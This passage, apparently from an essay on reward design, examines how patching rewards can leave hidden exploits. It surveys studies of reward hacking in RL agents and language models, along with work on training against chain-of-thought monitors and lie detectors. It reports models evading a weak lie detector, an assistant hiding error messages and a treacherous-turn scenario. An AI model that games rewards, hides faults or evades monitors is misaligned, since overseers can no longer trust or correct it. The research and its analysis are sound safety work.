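The utility function $U$ is the same in both cases, and only the range of options has changed. In the smile example, a weak AI can make people smile only by being useful to them, so tests of the weak AI reveal no problem with the goal.

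Arbital compares the tests to drawing balls from a barrel. Enough draws support a statistical conclusion about the rest of that barrel, but not about a different one. A designer who has patched an agent for months has drawn many times from the first barrel. *Patch resistance* warns that whatever someone had to patch until it worked will probably break when the agent is much more capable.

This form of context disaster requires no deception. Arbital distinguishes it from a "treacherous turn," in which an AI knows that its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The happiness AI could reach the opiate plan without having hidden anything, because the option was new.

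### Four strategies and two patches

Suppose an agent has four possible strategies. Strategy A earns 10 points and has a fault that shows on video. B earns 9 and also has a visible fault. C earns 8 and has a fault that doesn't show. D earns 7 and is what the designer wanted. Training finds whichever strategy earns the most, and the designer subtracts 100 points from it if it looks bad. Training first finds A, then B once A is penalized, then C once B is penalized. The designer doesn't penalize C because its fault doesn't show, so training never reaches D.

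| Strategy | Fault | Original reward | After penalizing A | After penalizing B too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Visible | **10** | −90 | −90 |
| B | Visible | 9 | **9** | −91 |
| C | Hidden | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| D | None | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The designer sees A and penalizes it, sees B and penalizes it, then sees C and stops. Both patches worked as intended. The designer never sees D and has no reason to make the third patch that would have produced it.

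If the designer patches only the faults they can see, Yudkowsky's argument implies that the loop stops at the highest-reward strategy without a visible fault. Suppose $h$ such strategies are hidden exploits and $g$ are good, and every ranking of their rewards is equally likely. The loop then ends at a hidden exploit with probability $h/(h+g)$, which is 1/2 when there is one of each. Strategies with visible faults change the number of patches needed but not this probability.

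So patching favors hidden exploits only if they are numerous or tend to earn more reward than good behavior. They may earn more because exploits often skip the difficult part of a task, as flipping the brick did. They may be numerous because a patch aimed at what the designer saw can leave a hidden version of the same behavior untouched. If the designer penalizes a robot for pressing too hard whenever the camera shows the skin dent, the nearest unblocked strategy is to press just as hard outside the camera's view.

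The table also shows two ways to avoid this series of patches. A penalty broad enough to cover A, B and C would lead directly to D. Adding 4 points to D at the start, raising it to 11, would do the same without anyone needing to know that C existed. Both require the designer to describe in general terms either what is wrong with the first three strategies or what is right about the fourth. Under Yudkowsky's third precondition, the designer can't do this exactly.

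### Whether more capable agents find more exploits

The table is based on the assumption that training always finds the strategy with the highest reward, but a weaker agent might miss A, B and C and settle on D. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faults that weaker ones miss. They wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored each agent on a second measure that represented the true objective.

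With five of the nine rewards, the true score fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behavior. In one task, which involved cars merging onto a highway, the reward was average speed, but the true objective was a short average commute. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

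Pan and colleagues also checked whether their flawed rewards were unrelated to the true objective. In most cases, reward and true score had a strong positive correlation, even where agents went on to exploit the difference between them. The correlation was higher early in training than late, so a designer who measured it on a half-trained agent would have been too optimistic.

The other four rewards caused no such fall. In Riverraid, agents that earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more game points as their networks grew, because they flew past more checkpoints. One of the five bad cases is debatable. The insulin reward measured health risk, while the true objective was the patient's costs. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and many designers would be happy with that. The experiment involved no patching, so it supports the claim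 that stronger agents find new exploits but doesn't show that those exploits resemble earlier ones.

Later results on language models are mixed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar design with models that answer questions about images. Under a reward that encouraged refusing to answer, a judge model classed 42.6% of responses as hacking for a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. The largest model still gave worse answers than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for hacking in a coding environment, which is closer to the older finding.

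Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Agents with stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though never zero. A gap can also mean that the agent tried to build the program properly and failed, so the gaps may have shrunk partly because stronger models are more competent. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant overall trend in hacking over time, but did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

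Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. A more capable agent can find more exploits, but it can also do more of the work honestly. Strategy D is worth 7 points to an agent that always succeeds at it, but an average of 0.7 to one that succeeds once in ten attempts, so the weaker agent gains more from an exploit it can manage. Consistent with this explanation, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking increased with task difficulty for most of the five models it tested. If the explanation is right, a stronger agent may hack less on today's tasks, but more again when its designers give it harder ones.

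### Whether trained agents meet the preconditions

The happiness AI compares outcomes and picks the best. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may instead just have habits that training strengthened because they earned reward. But the first precondition also allows for "some other search," and the training algorithm is a search. If a patch blocks one habit, training will strengthen whatever else earns reward under the remaining terms, whether or not the policy can plan.

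The argument is less certain in practice. Training can strengthen only behavior that the agent has tried, so the agent can't learn an exploit it never stumbles on, just as the Lego agent rewarded only for success couldn't learn to stack. If the designer retrains from scratch, there is also no particular reason to expect the new policy to resemble the old one, except that both earn reward from many of the same terms. If training instead continues from the old policy, small adjustments to the old habits are the easiest changes to find.

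Some experiments suggest that models do tend to return to exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that solved problems legitimately for part of their training and then returned to hacking. To find out why, the researchers limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to training. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. When they used easier problems instead, one of the two models never returned to hacking. The models' behavior followed the available reward, as the first precondition requires, and explaining it does not require assuming that the models were planning.

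Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to the happiness story in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a model on simulated regulations and turned each exploit into a new rule. The model kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds, and its later plans often used the same mechanism in terms that complied with the new wording.

### Listing what is allowed

As an alternative, Yudkowsky proposes that designers confine an AI to strategies they have approved, described in deliberately narrow categories, rather than let it consider every policy that no one has banned. In the four-strategy table, a designer who approves only D doesn't need to notice the fault in C.

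Lists of bans and lists of approved strategies will both be incomplete in a rich domain. An agent may do something its designers didn't ban, but it can't use a strategy they didn't approve, even an excellent one. A robot confined to approved ways of scratching an arm may be slow and may fail with an unusual patient, and the patient will tell its designers. The designers also have to describe the approved strategies narrowly enough, because an approved stroke can still hurt if "scratch the arm with light strokes" sets no limit on force.

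## The view that patching and checking is sound engineering

People who defend patching compare it with the realistic alternative, which is to use the first draft of the reward, rather than with getting the reward right, as the critics so far have done. In the Lego project, using the first draft would have meant keeping an arm that flips bricks.

Designers also learn things from failures that would be hard to learn any other way. Popov and colleagues traced the flipped brick to a reward term that used the wrong reference point, and a designer who knows the cause of a fault can usually correct it. Defenders therefore expect most patches to follow from a correct diagnosis and remove the fault, rather than leave a hidden exploit behind. The Lego project went through at least three such failures and ended with an arm that stacked bricks.

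*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to AI systems with harmful aims. If researchers can detect such aims, they can look for ways to prevent or remove them by "iterating (or even training)" against the detector. This is more useful when the detector is more robust. One reader asked whether iterating against a detector differs from optimizing against it. If it doesn't, a designer who patches until the behavior passes inspection makes the inspection as unreliable as a training algorithm would.

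### Testing designs versus training them to pass

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the difference is large. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarizes his example, which is about training whole AI systems, but the same calculation works for reward functions. Suppose that 10% of a team's designs are good, and that a test passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones. A design that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

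Now suppose the team adds a penalty during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that every bad design that fails is a small adjustment away from a bad design that passes. Training is very good at finding small adjustments, so nearly every design will pass, and about 10% of them will be good, as before. He concedes that this isn't strictly a mathematical result, because it depends on the path training takes, but he thinks 10% is likely.

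He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence into French. The first person who manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and the first person to read it gets the translation from ChatGPT. Both use the same test, but Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

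If a patching loop worked like Alice, the designer would discard each failed reward and write an unrelated one. The first reward to pass would be good with probability 50%, however many rounds it took, because every draft comes from the same pool and faces the same test. Since 18% of drafts pass, the designer would need 5.6 drafts on average. A longer search does no harm here, unlike in the example of picking the best-looking of ten candidates, because a designer who stops at the first pass never raises the standard.

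When a reward fails, most designers use the details of the failure to revise it rather than start over, and this can help a bad design pass. If bad designs now pass half the time, then out of 1,000 patched designs, 90 good ones and 450 bad ones pass, so a patched design that passes has only about a 17% chance of being good. The designer also gets a pass sooner, after 1.9 patched designs on average, and so may well think the work is going better.

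This calculation assumes that patches do nothing to make designs good, which is unfair to patching. Bayes' rule shows how much improvement would make up for the weaker test:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

When bad designs pass half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the ratio of the good designs' pass rate to the bad designs' pass rate falls from 9 to 1.8. To compensate, patching has to multiply the odds that a design is good by five, from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises the share of good designs from 10% to about 36%.

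| How the designer gets new designs | Share that are good | Bad designs that pass | Average number tried | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent redrafts | 10% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Patches that only help designs pass | 10% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Patches that also improve designs | 36% | 50% | 1.6 | 50% |
| Training until the design passes | 10% | Nearly all | 1 | About 10% |

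When patches improve designs this much, patching needs less than a third as many training runs as redrafting to give the same confidence. The case for patching as sound engineering therefore depends on how often a patch improves the design, compared with how often it only makes the design's flaws harder to find.

### Which patches resemble redrafts

MacDermott acknowledges that researchers who test their designs use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they usually want the highest score they can get. He still thinks this is much closer to random redrafting than to training on the test.

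Reward patching is somewhere between the two. A training algorithm can make thousands of small adjustments in response to the test result, while a designer makes a handful of edits and usually has a reason for each. But the designer still responds to what the test revealed, and keeps most of the old reward. It is as if Alice told everyone who failed which words they got wrong and let them try again, and some learned a little French while others learned only the sentence.

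A penalty on a named behavior is usually the patch closest to training on the test. If a small change in behavior avoids the penalty, a bad design can pass with little improvement.

Redesigning the reward from scratch is closest to a redraft. If the new reward is bad, nothing has helped the resulting policy pass inspection, so bad designs should still pass at a rate near the original 10%. This holds only if the designer really starts again, because writing the new reward around a list of ten earlier complaints would help it pass as much as adding ten penalties would.

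How closely reweighting resembles training on the test depends on how the designer chooses the weights. A single large change made for a good reason may produce a policy very different from the old one. Repeatedly adjusting the same weights until the video shows no visible failures is much more like training on the test, although the designer does it by hand and can adjust only a few numbers.

### What a long run of failures means

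The 50% figure holds for any number of rounds only if the designer knows that 10% of designs are good, and in practice nobody knows the base rate. The drafts also come from the same person, with the same understanding of the task. A commenter on MacDermott's argument pointed out that such ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so each failure is evidence that later drafts will fail too.

Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy for this designer, with 19% of drafts good, or hard, with 1% good. The average is still 10%, and a first draft that passes is still good with probability 50%. On an easy task, 25.2% of drafts pass, and on a hard one, 10.8% do. Ten failures in a row are almost six times as likely on a hard task as on an easy one, so after ten failures the chance that the task is easy is only 15%, and the expected share of good drafts falls to 3.6%. If the eleventh draft passes,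 it is good with probability about 25%, half the probability for a first draft that passes.

Designers may well feel that a reward which passes after ten failures can be trusted. If each version patched the last, the designer could have learned enough from those failures to justify that trust. But if the drafts were unrelated, the eleventh gained nothing from the first ten, and the designer has learned only that the task is probably hard. The sensible response may then be to abandon that approach to the reward rather than keep writing drafts until one passes.

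### Debugging rewards written by a language model

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested patching where success was easy to count, mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees only the squares near it, and the environment rewards it only for finishing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote extra rewards to guide the agent.

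One of these rewards gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total while reaching the goal in only about 5% of attempts. As with the boat that circled its green blocks, the problem was visible in the success rate but not in the reward total.

The researchers built a patching loop around this comparison. They trained an agent on each new reward for 500 attempts, then measured its average reward and success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the language model received a warning about reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it received a warning that its reward might be too weak to guide the agent. The model then revised the reward, up to three times, and a new agent trained on the final version for 3,000 attempts. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times with different random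 seeds.

They also compared the loop with several simpler methods, on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, a harder task that involves searching along a corridor.

| Source of the reward | Success on DoorKey-8×8 | Success on KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model's first draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using scores alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
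| Revised using scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The full loop beat the first draft by about 39 points on one task and 55 on the other. Extra training doesn't explain the gains. Agents reached 57.9% and 54.8% when they trained on the first draft for as many attempts as the whole loop used.

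But the results don't establish that patching beats redrafting. Picking the best of three unrelated drafts recovered most of the gain on DoorKey-8×8, and with ten runs per method, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this approach and the full loop on either task. The list of common faults also accounted for much of the gain, and a designer can consult such a list before seeing any failure. When the researchers supplied the same list and a complete description of the environment for the first draft, the advantage of revising it shrank. Across three language models and two tasks, the effect of revision ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

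The warnings could also do harm. Wang and colleagues tried the loop on simulated robots learning to run and hop, where there was no goal to reach and the success rate was always zero. Rewards were large, so the hacking warning appeared every round, and the language model kept removing parts of the reward that worked. With the hopping robot, the loop scored 525, while an agent trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of attempts scored 882. Even on KeyCorridor, switching off the hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%, though this may have been luck, since each version had only three runs.

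The grid worlds are close to the best case for patching. Reaching the goal was the whole task, so the success rate measured the true objective almost directly, and an agent that walked in circles could not pass. In the terms of MacDermott's example, hardly any bad designs pass such a test, however the designer changes the reward. But for the running robots, the loop checked for a kind of success that didn't exist, and the same procedure made good rewards worse.

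### Which tests belong in training

MacDermott concedes that his figures of 10% and 90% are generous. If only 1% of designs are good and the test passes good ones just twice as often as bad ones, a design that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Training on the test would leave that chance near 1%, so testing is still better, but neither gives anyone a reason to trust the result.

He notes that several mediocre tests can together be as informative as one good test if they are independent. A design that starts with a 1% chance of being good would have about a 56% chance after passing seven independent tests, each twice as likely to pass a good design as a bad one. Seven videos from the same camera aren't independent, because whatever one of them misses, the others probably miss too.

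He mainly argued against the belief that people who detect a bad design must either stop development or train against the detector, since they can also discard the design and try another. This is easy for a small simulated robot, but few organizations could discard several of the largest language models. A team that can try only two designs has about a 33% chance that at least one passes his original test. If neither does, the team has to stop, use a design that failed, or fix one of them.

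Training on the test may then be the better choice, even though it weakens the test. Suppose it makes every design pass but also raises the share of good designs to 60%. Passing would no longer help the team tell good designs from bad ones, but the team would get a good design 60% of the time, compared with 50% from redrafting. MacDermott's 10% figure excludes this possibility because it rests on the assumption that training on the test only makes bad designs better disguised.

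*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on some of these signals. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, and a monitor is a program that checks this reasoning for bad intentions. The essay points out that the usual ways of training language models to behave well already depend on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for good behavior, such as a judge's opinion of the answer. It argues that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest, with exceptions such as reward hacking on long tasks. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, defends research on training with signals from inside a model. He doesn't know whether using them in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would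 be a mistake not to find out.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehavior. He thinks the burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to use the technique.

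The essay accepts that a proxy is much less informative once developers have trained on it, so it recommends keeping some proxies out of training. It also recommends having a judge model describe misbehavior at several levels of generality. Developers would then train the misbehaving model on a principle that covers the whole class, including versions that are harder to notice, which the essay considers better than penalizing each instance. For the robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm, that would mean teaching it to keep its force comfortable everywhere, whether or not the camera can see the skin. The essay is more optimistic about training out careless work and reward hacking than about training out scheming, and it advises that developers should probably not deploy a system caught scheming.

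Training seems to spoil a test less when the test is harder to evade. The essay describes an experiment in which FAR, an AI safety research group, trained language models using a lie detector that read their internal activity. When FAR used one common training method and a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or when a strong penalty kept the models close to their honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time.

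MacDermott's 10% figure comes from a test that bad designs can pass after a small adjustment. A count of finished Lego stacks is much harder to satisfy with a small adjustment, because the easiest way to raise the count is probably to stack bricks.

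## The view that a patched reward should be read as evidence of intent

All the arguments so far assume that the agent will maximize whatever reward function the patching loop ends with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption in their method, inverse reward design. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective, but only for the environments the designer had in mind while writing it. For example, if the designer tuned the reward on lawns and dirt paths, it is evidence about grass and dirt but not about lava.

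Inverse reward design starts with the reward function and infers which true objectives would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it. This reverses the designer's problem, which is to start with a true objective and find a reward function that produces good behavior.

### From a written reward to a range of true ones

The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment where they test them. Combined with Bayes' rule, it gives the probability that a candidate $w$ is the true reward $w^*$:

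$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\,dv.$$

Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, so its weights describe it completely. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$. An agent that follows $\tilde w$ there collects the features $\tilde\phi$ on average, and $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is the value of that behavior if $w$ is the true reward. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone sees the written reward. $\beta$ represents the designer's skill, with 0 meaning that the designer picks rewards at random. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward $v$ the designer could have written, where $\phi_v$ are the features that $v$ would lead the agent to collect. Dividing by $\tilde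 Z(w)$ keeps a candidate $w$ from getting a higher probability just because it assigns high values to all behavior.

The written weights affect the numerator only through the behavior they produce in training. Suppose a robot can reach its target by six steps on dirt or four steps on grass. Every step loses 1 point, and the designer may or may not want an extra 2-point penalty for each grass step. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. The dirt route is worth −6 either way, while the grass route is worth −12 with the extra penalty and −4 without it. With $\beta = 1$ and only these two behaviors available, a designer who minds grass would choose the dirt route 99.8% of the time, and one who doesn't would choose it 11.9% of the time. If both kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, the chance that this one minds grass is now 89%.

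Suppose there is also lava, which neither route crosses, and the agent initially thinks it equally likely that every step on it loses 10 points or that every step earns 10. The formula multiplies the lava weight by zero on both routes, so every value of that weight explains the designer's choice equally well, and the odds stay at 50:50. Even if the designer wrote a weight of 0 for lava, the agent has no reason to conclude that the designer is indifferent to it.

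### Planning for the worst case

This uncertainty is useful only if it affects what the agent does. Suppose a new map offers a five-step route with one step on lava and an eight-step route entirely on dirt. An agent that follows the written reward literally compares −5 with −8 and crosses the lava. An agent that averages over the possible true rewards also crosses, because +10 and −10 cancel.

Hadfield-Menell's group therefore made the agent cautious. It draws a set of candidate weights $w_i$ from the distribution above and chooses the route $\xi$ with the best worst case:

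$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} \; w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

At worst the lava route is worth −15, so the agent takes the detour. In the experiments, taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. The stepwise minimum requires only that each terrain get a low reward in at least one sample, while the whole-route minimum requires a single sample that gives every terrain a low reward.

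The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In one version, the robot could detect lava but had never encountered it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally.

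Two harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per cell instead of terrain labels. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with nothing for lava. The method still helped when the researchers fitted this reward directly to the measurements, using 1,000 examples of each of the three terrains they had planned for. It did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as one of those three. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, which made the task harder for every method.

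No human designers took part in these experiments, and in the two simpler versions the researchers picked the written rewards at random. The Lavaland results therefore support the claim that the inference works when terrain is missing, but they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list human studies and a model of systematic rather than random errors as future work.

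### A history of patches

A patching loop produces a whole series of written rewards. Normally the designer discards each one when its replacement is ready. He and Dragan keep them all as evidence. Let $\tilde\phi_i$ be the features that the agent collects under the $i$-th written reward, in the environment that the designer inspected while writing it, and let $\tilde Z_i(w)$ be the matching sum for that environment. After $n$ rewards, the probability $P_n(w)$ that $w$ is the true reward is

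$$P_n(w) \;\propto\; P(w) \times \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde\phi_1}}{\tilde Z_1(w)} \times \dots \times \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde\phi_n}}{\tilde Z_n(w)}.$$

Each factor depends on what the agent did in the environment the designer was looking at. A patch the designer wrote after a near-collision at a merge is evidence about merging but has little bearing on driving on an empty road. In one version of the method, every new reward has to work in all the environments collected so far. In the other, the designer writes a separate reward for each new environment, which earlier research found easier.

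*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on imperfect rewards, assumes instead that once the true reward is fixed, the written reward doesn't depend on the environment. This assumption may suit a reward written before the agent is run, but it hardly describes one that a designer has patched after ten observed failures.

The final reward in a series can also omit preferences that the designer never had to express. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer, Alice, who is building an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward considers only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and she considers the job done. But her reward doesn't penalize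 overnight flights, and the assistant later books one because it is cheap. Inverse reward design can't prevent this by inference alone, because it learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight was best.

Their remedy is to have Alice choose between rewards that lead to imperfect behavior. One reward would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which is evidence that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five small choices like this led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The simulated designers answered using the same formula that the method used to interpret their answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well real people would answer.

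### Choosing the next environment to inspect

He and Dragan also let the system decide what the designer should look at next. They model patching as a decision problem whose state consists of the environments collected so far and the true reward, which the system can't see. At each step, the system proposes another environment and the designer responds with a revised reward. The aim is good behavior in the environments the agent will meet after release, which aren't available during development.

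Since the system can't measure that directly, it proposes the environment expected to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward the most:

$$f(M) = \mathbb{H}[w \mid \text{history}] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{H}[w \mid \text{history},\, M,\, \tilde w_{\text{new}}]\,\big].$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation averages over the rewards that the designer might write for $M$. In the example with the two routes, there was an 89% chance that the designer minded grass, which leaves 0.49 bits of uncertainty. The chance that the designer minded lava was 50%, which leaves 1 bit. A map that tests only grass can therefore provide at most 0.49 bits of information, while one that tests only lava could provide up to 1, so the system would tend to propose the lava map.

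This criterion favors environments where the plausible true rewards would lead to different behavior. The current written reward often fails in those environments, but the criterion does not select for failure itself.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including progress and distance from other vehicles. There were about 274,000 possible layouts for development and 91,000 for deployment, far too many for anyone to inspect. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next layout: using their criterion, choosing at random, and taking the most crowded one.

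The researchers ran nine rounds of patching with simulated designers and evaluated the results in 500 deployment layouts. The reward inferred with their criterion led to driving closer to the best possible than did the rewards from the other two methods or the designer's latest written reward taken literally, and these differences were statistically significant. The simulated designers chose rewards by the formula that the inference assumes, but with a lower $\beta$, so they were less reliable than the system assumed.

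The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward for comparison, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Their criterion led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behavior as worse in the layouts the criterion proposed than in the crowded ones, which suggests that the proposed layouts revealed faults better.

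Some of the layouts with the worst ratings involved no violations. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a crash. A designer who searched only for broken rules would have missed these cases, and it took a person watching the car to object to them.

### When the designer accepts a hidden exploit

The whole inference depends on the designer's accepted rewards producing good behavior in the environments the designer inspected. A hidden exploit violates this assumption.

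A care robot scratches a patient's arm. One reward leads to three gentle scratches a minute and another to five hard ones, and the force doesn't show on video. The designer sees five scratches instead of three and keeps the second reward. The system initially assigns equal probability to two possible true rewards. In one, each scratch is worth 1 point whatever the force. In the other, each hard scratch also costs 2 points, so five of them are worth −5 in total. With $\beta = 1$, a designer with full information would choose the hard scratches 88% of the time under the first reward and 0.03% of the time under the second. The system therefore assigns a 99.96% probability to the reward in which force doesn't matter.

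Caution is little help after that. Even if the agent draws 500 candidate rewards, there is about an 83% chance that none of them penalizes force. The system is also unlikely to propose a test of force, because the answer could provide only about 0.005 bits of information. It remained uncertain about lava because it had no evidence, but here misleading evidence makes it confident. Inverse reward design is therefore much better suited to environments the designer never inspected than to faults the designer missed during inspection.

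More patches can make this worse because the formula multiplies the evidence from each written reward as though the designer's mistakes were independent. One accepted exploit gives odds of about 2,600 to 1 that force is unimportant, and a second raises them to almost 7 million to 1, even if the same camera angle caused both mistakes.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a related result for systems that learn from people's comparisons of behavior. If people see only part of what happens, the learned reward favors whatever looks best to them. In one example, a software assistant learns to hide error messages because its user takes a clean log as a good sign. The theorem doesn't cover rewards written by hand, but a designer who patches one after watching videos is in much the same position as that user.

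A possible repair is to credit feedback to the behavior that the person believed had occurred, as Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Approval of the hovering robot hand would then count in favor of grasping, because the evaluators thought they saw it grasp. For the care robot, this means evaluating the accepted policy as if it gave five gentle scratches. Both candidate rewards then explain the designer's choice equally well, so the odds on force return to 50:50 and a cautious agent presses gently.

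The repair requires a model of what the designer saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model can leave too much ambiguity to rule out very bad policies. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and does not test the idea.

### Features, computation and caution

Inverse reward design also needs features that can express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their robot had received terrain as color values, probably no weighted sum of them would have represented what the designer wanted. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer a procedure for choosing features. The designer starts with basic objectives, derives measurable outcomes from them, and selects a subset using a diagram of which outcomes cause which. The designer's answers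 to questions about their preferences then narrow the range of weights, and the method keeps a region of acceptable weights instead of committing to one setting early. The procedure should make the designer less likely to forget an outcome such as contact force, provided they think of comfort as an objective.

Designers often add a feature while patching, and He and Dragan allow for this by recalculating all the earlier evidence with the new feature included. This could backfire if an exploit went unnoticed. If the designer discovers the hard scratching and adds a force term, the system will measure the force used by the policies the designer accepted earlier and count each one as evidence that pressing hard is fine. The new patch then has to outweigh the old ones. A designer who knows which rewards passed by mistake would do better to delete them from the history.

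The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. To propose one environment, He and Dragan's system considers 500 candidate rewards in 64 environments, which means solving 32,000 planning problems. This took four minutes with a simplified car model that could plan hundreds of routes at once. If each problem required training a policy by reinforcement learning, the method would need too much computation to be practical, since the typical automated reward search described earlier trained only 40 policies in total. He and Dragan leave this as an open problem. Their method also works best when the development environments include everything the agent will meet later, because it can't propose a map with lava, for example, if the simulator has no lava.

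Caution can also make an agent miss rewards. In the example with the two routes, the unknown terrain was as likely to earn 10 points as to lose 10, and the agent avoided it either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold." They expected the solution to be for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions, which is roughly what the later methods do. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines caution with such questions. The agent plans cautiously while it collects a batch of new environments, asks the designer about them, and updates its estimate before the next batch. In his grid-world tests, the agent adapted quickly to features it hadn't encountered before.

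Asking questions doesn't resolve every mismatch between the designer's picture of the task and the real task. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a designer who is wrong about which of two switches leads to safety. Any reward that makes the agent press the correct switch will look wrong to this designer, so they argue that there is no single true reward to infer. But their example depends on rewarding the press of a particular switch, and a reward for ending up safe would work whichever switch was correct. They also report that a modified version of inverse reward design violated the designer's expectations in nearly all their grid-world tests. That version didn't calculate probabilities, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

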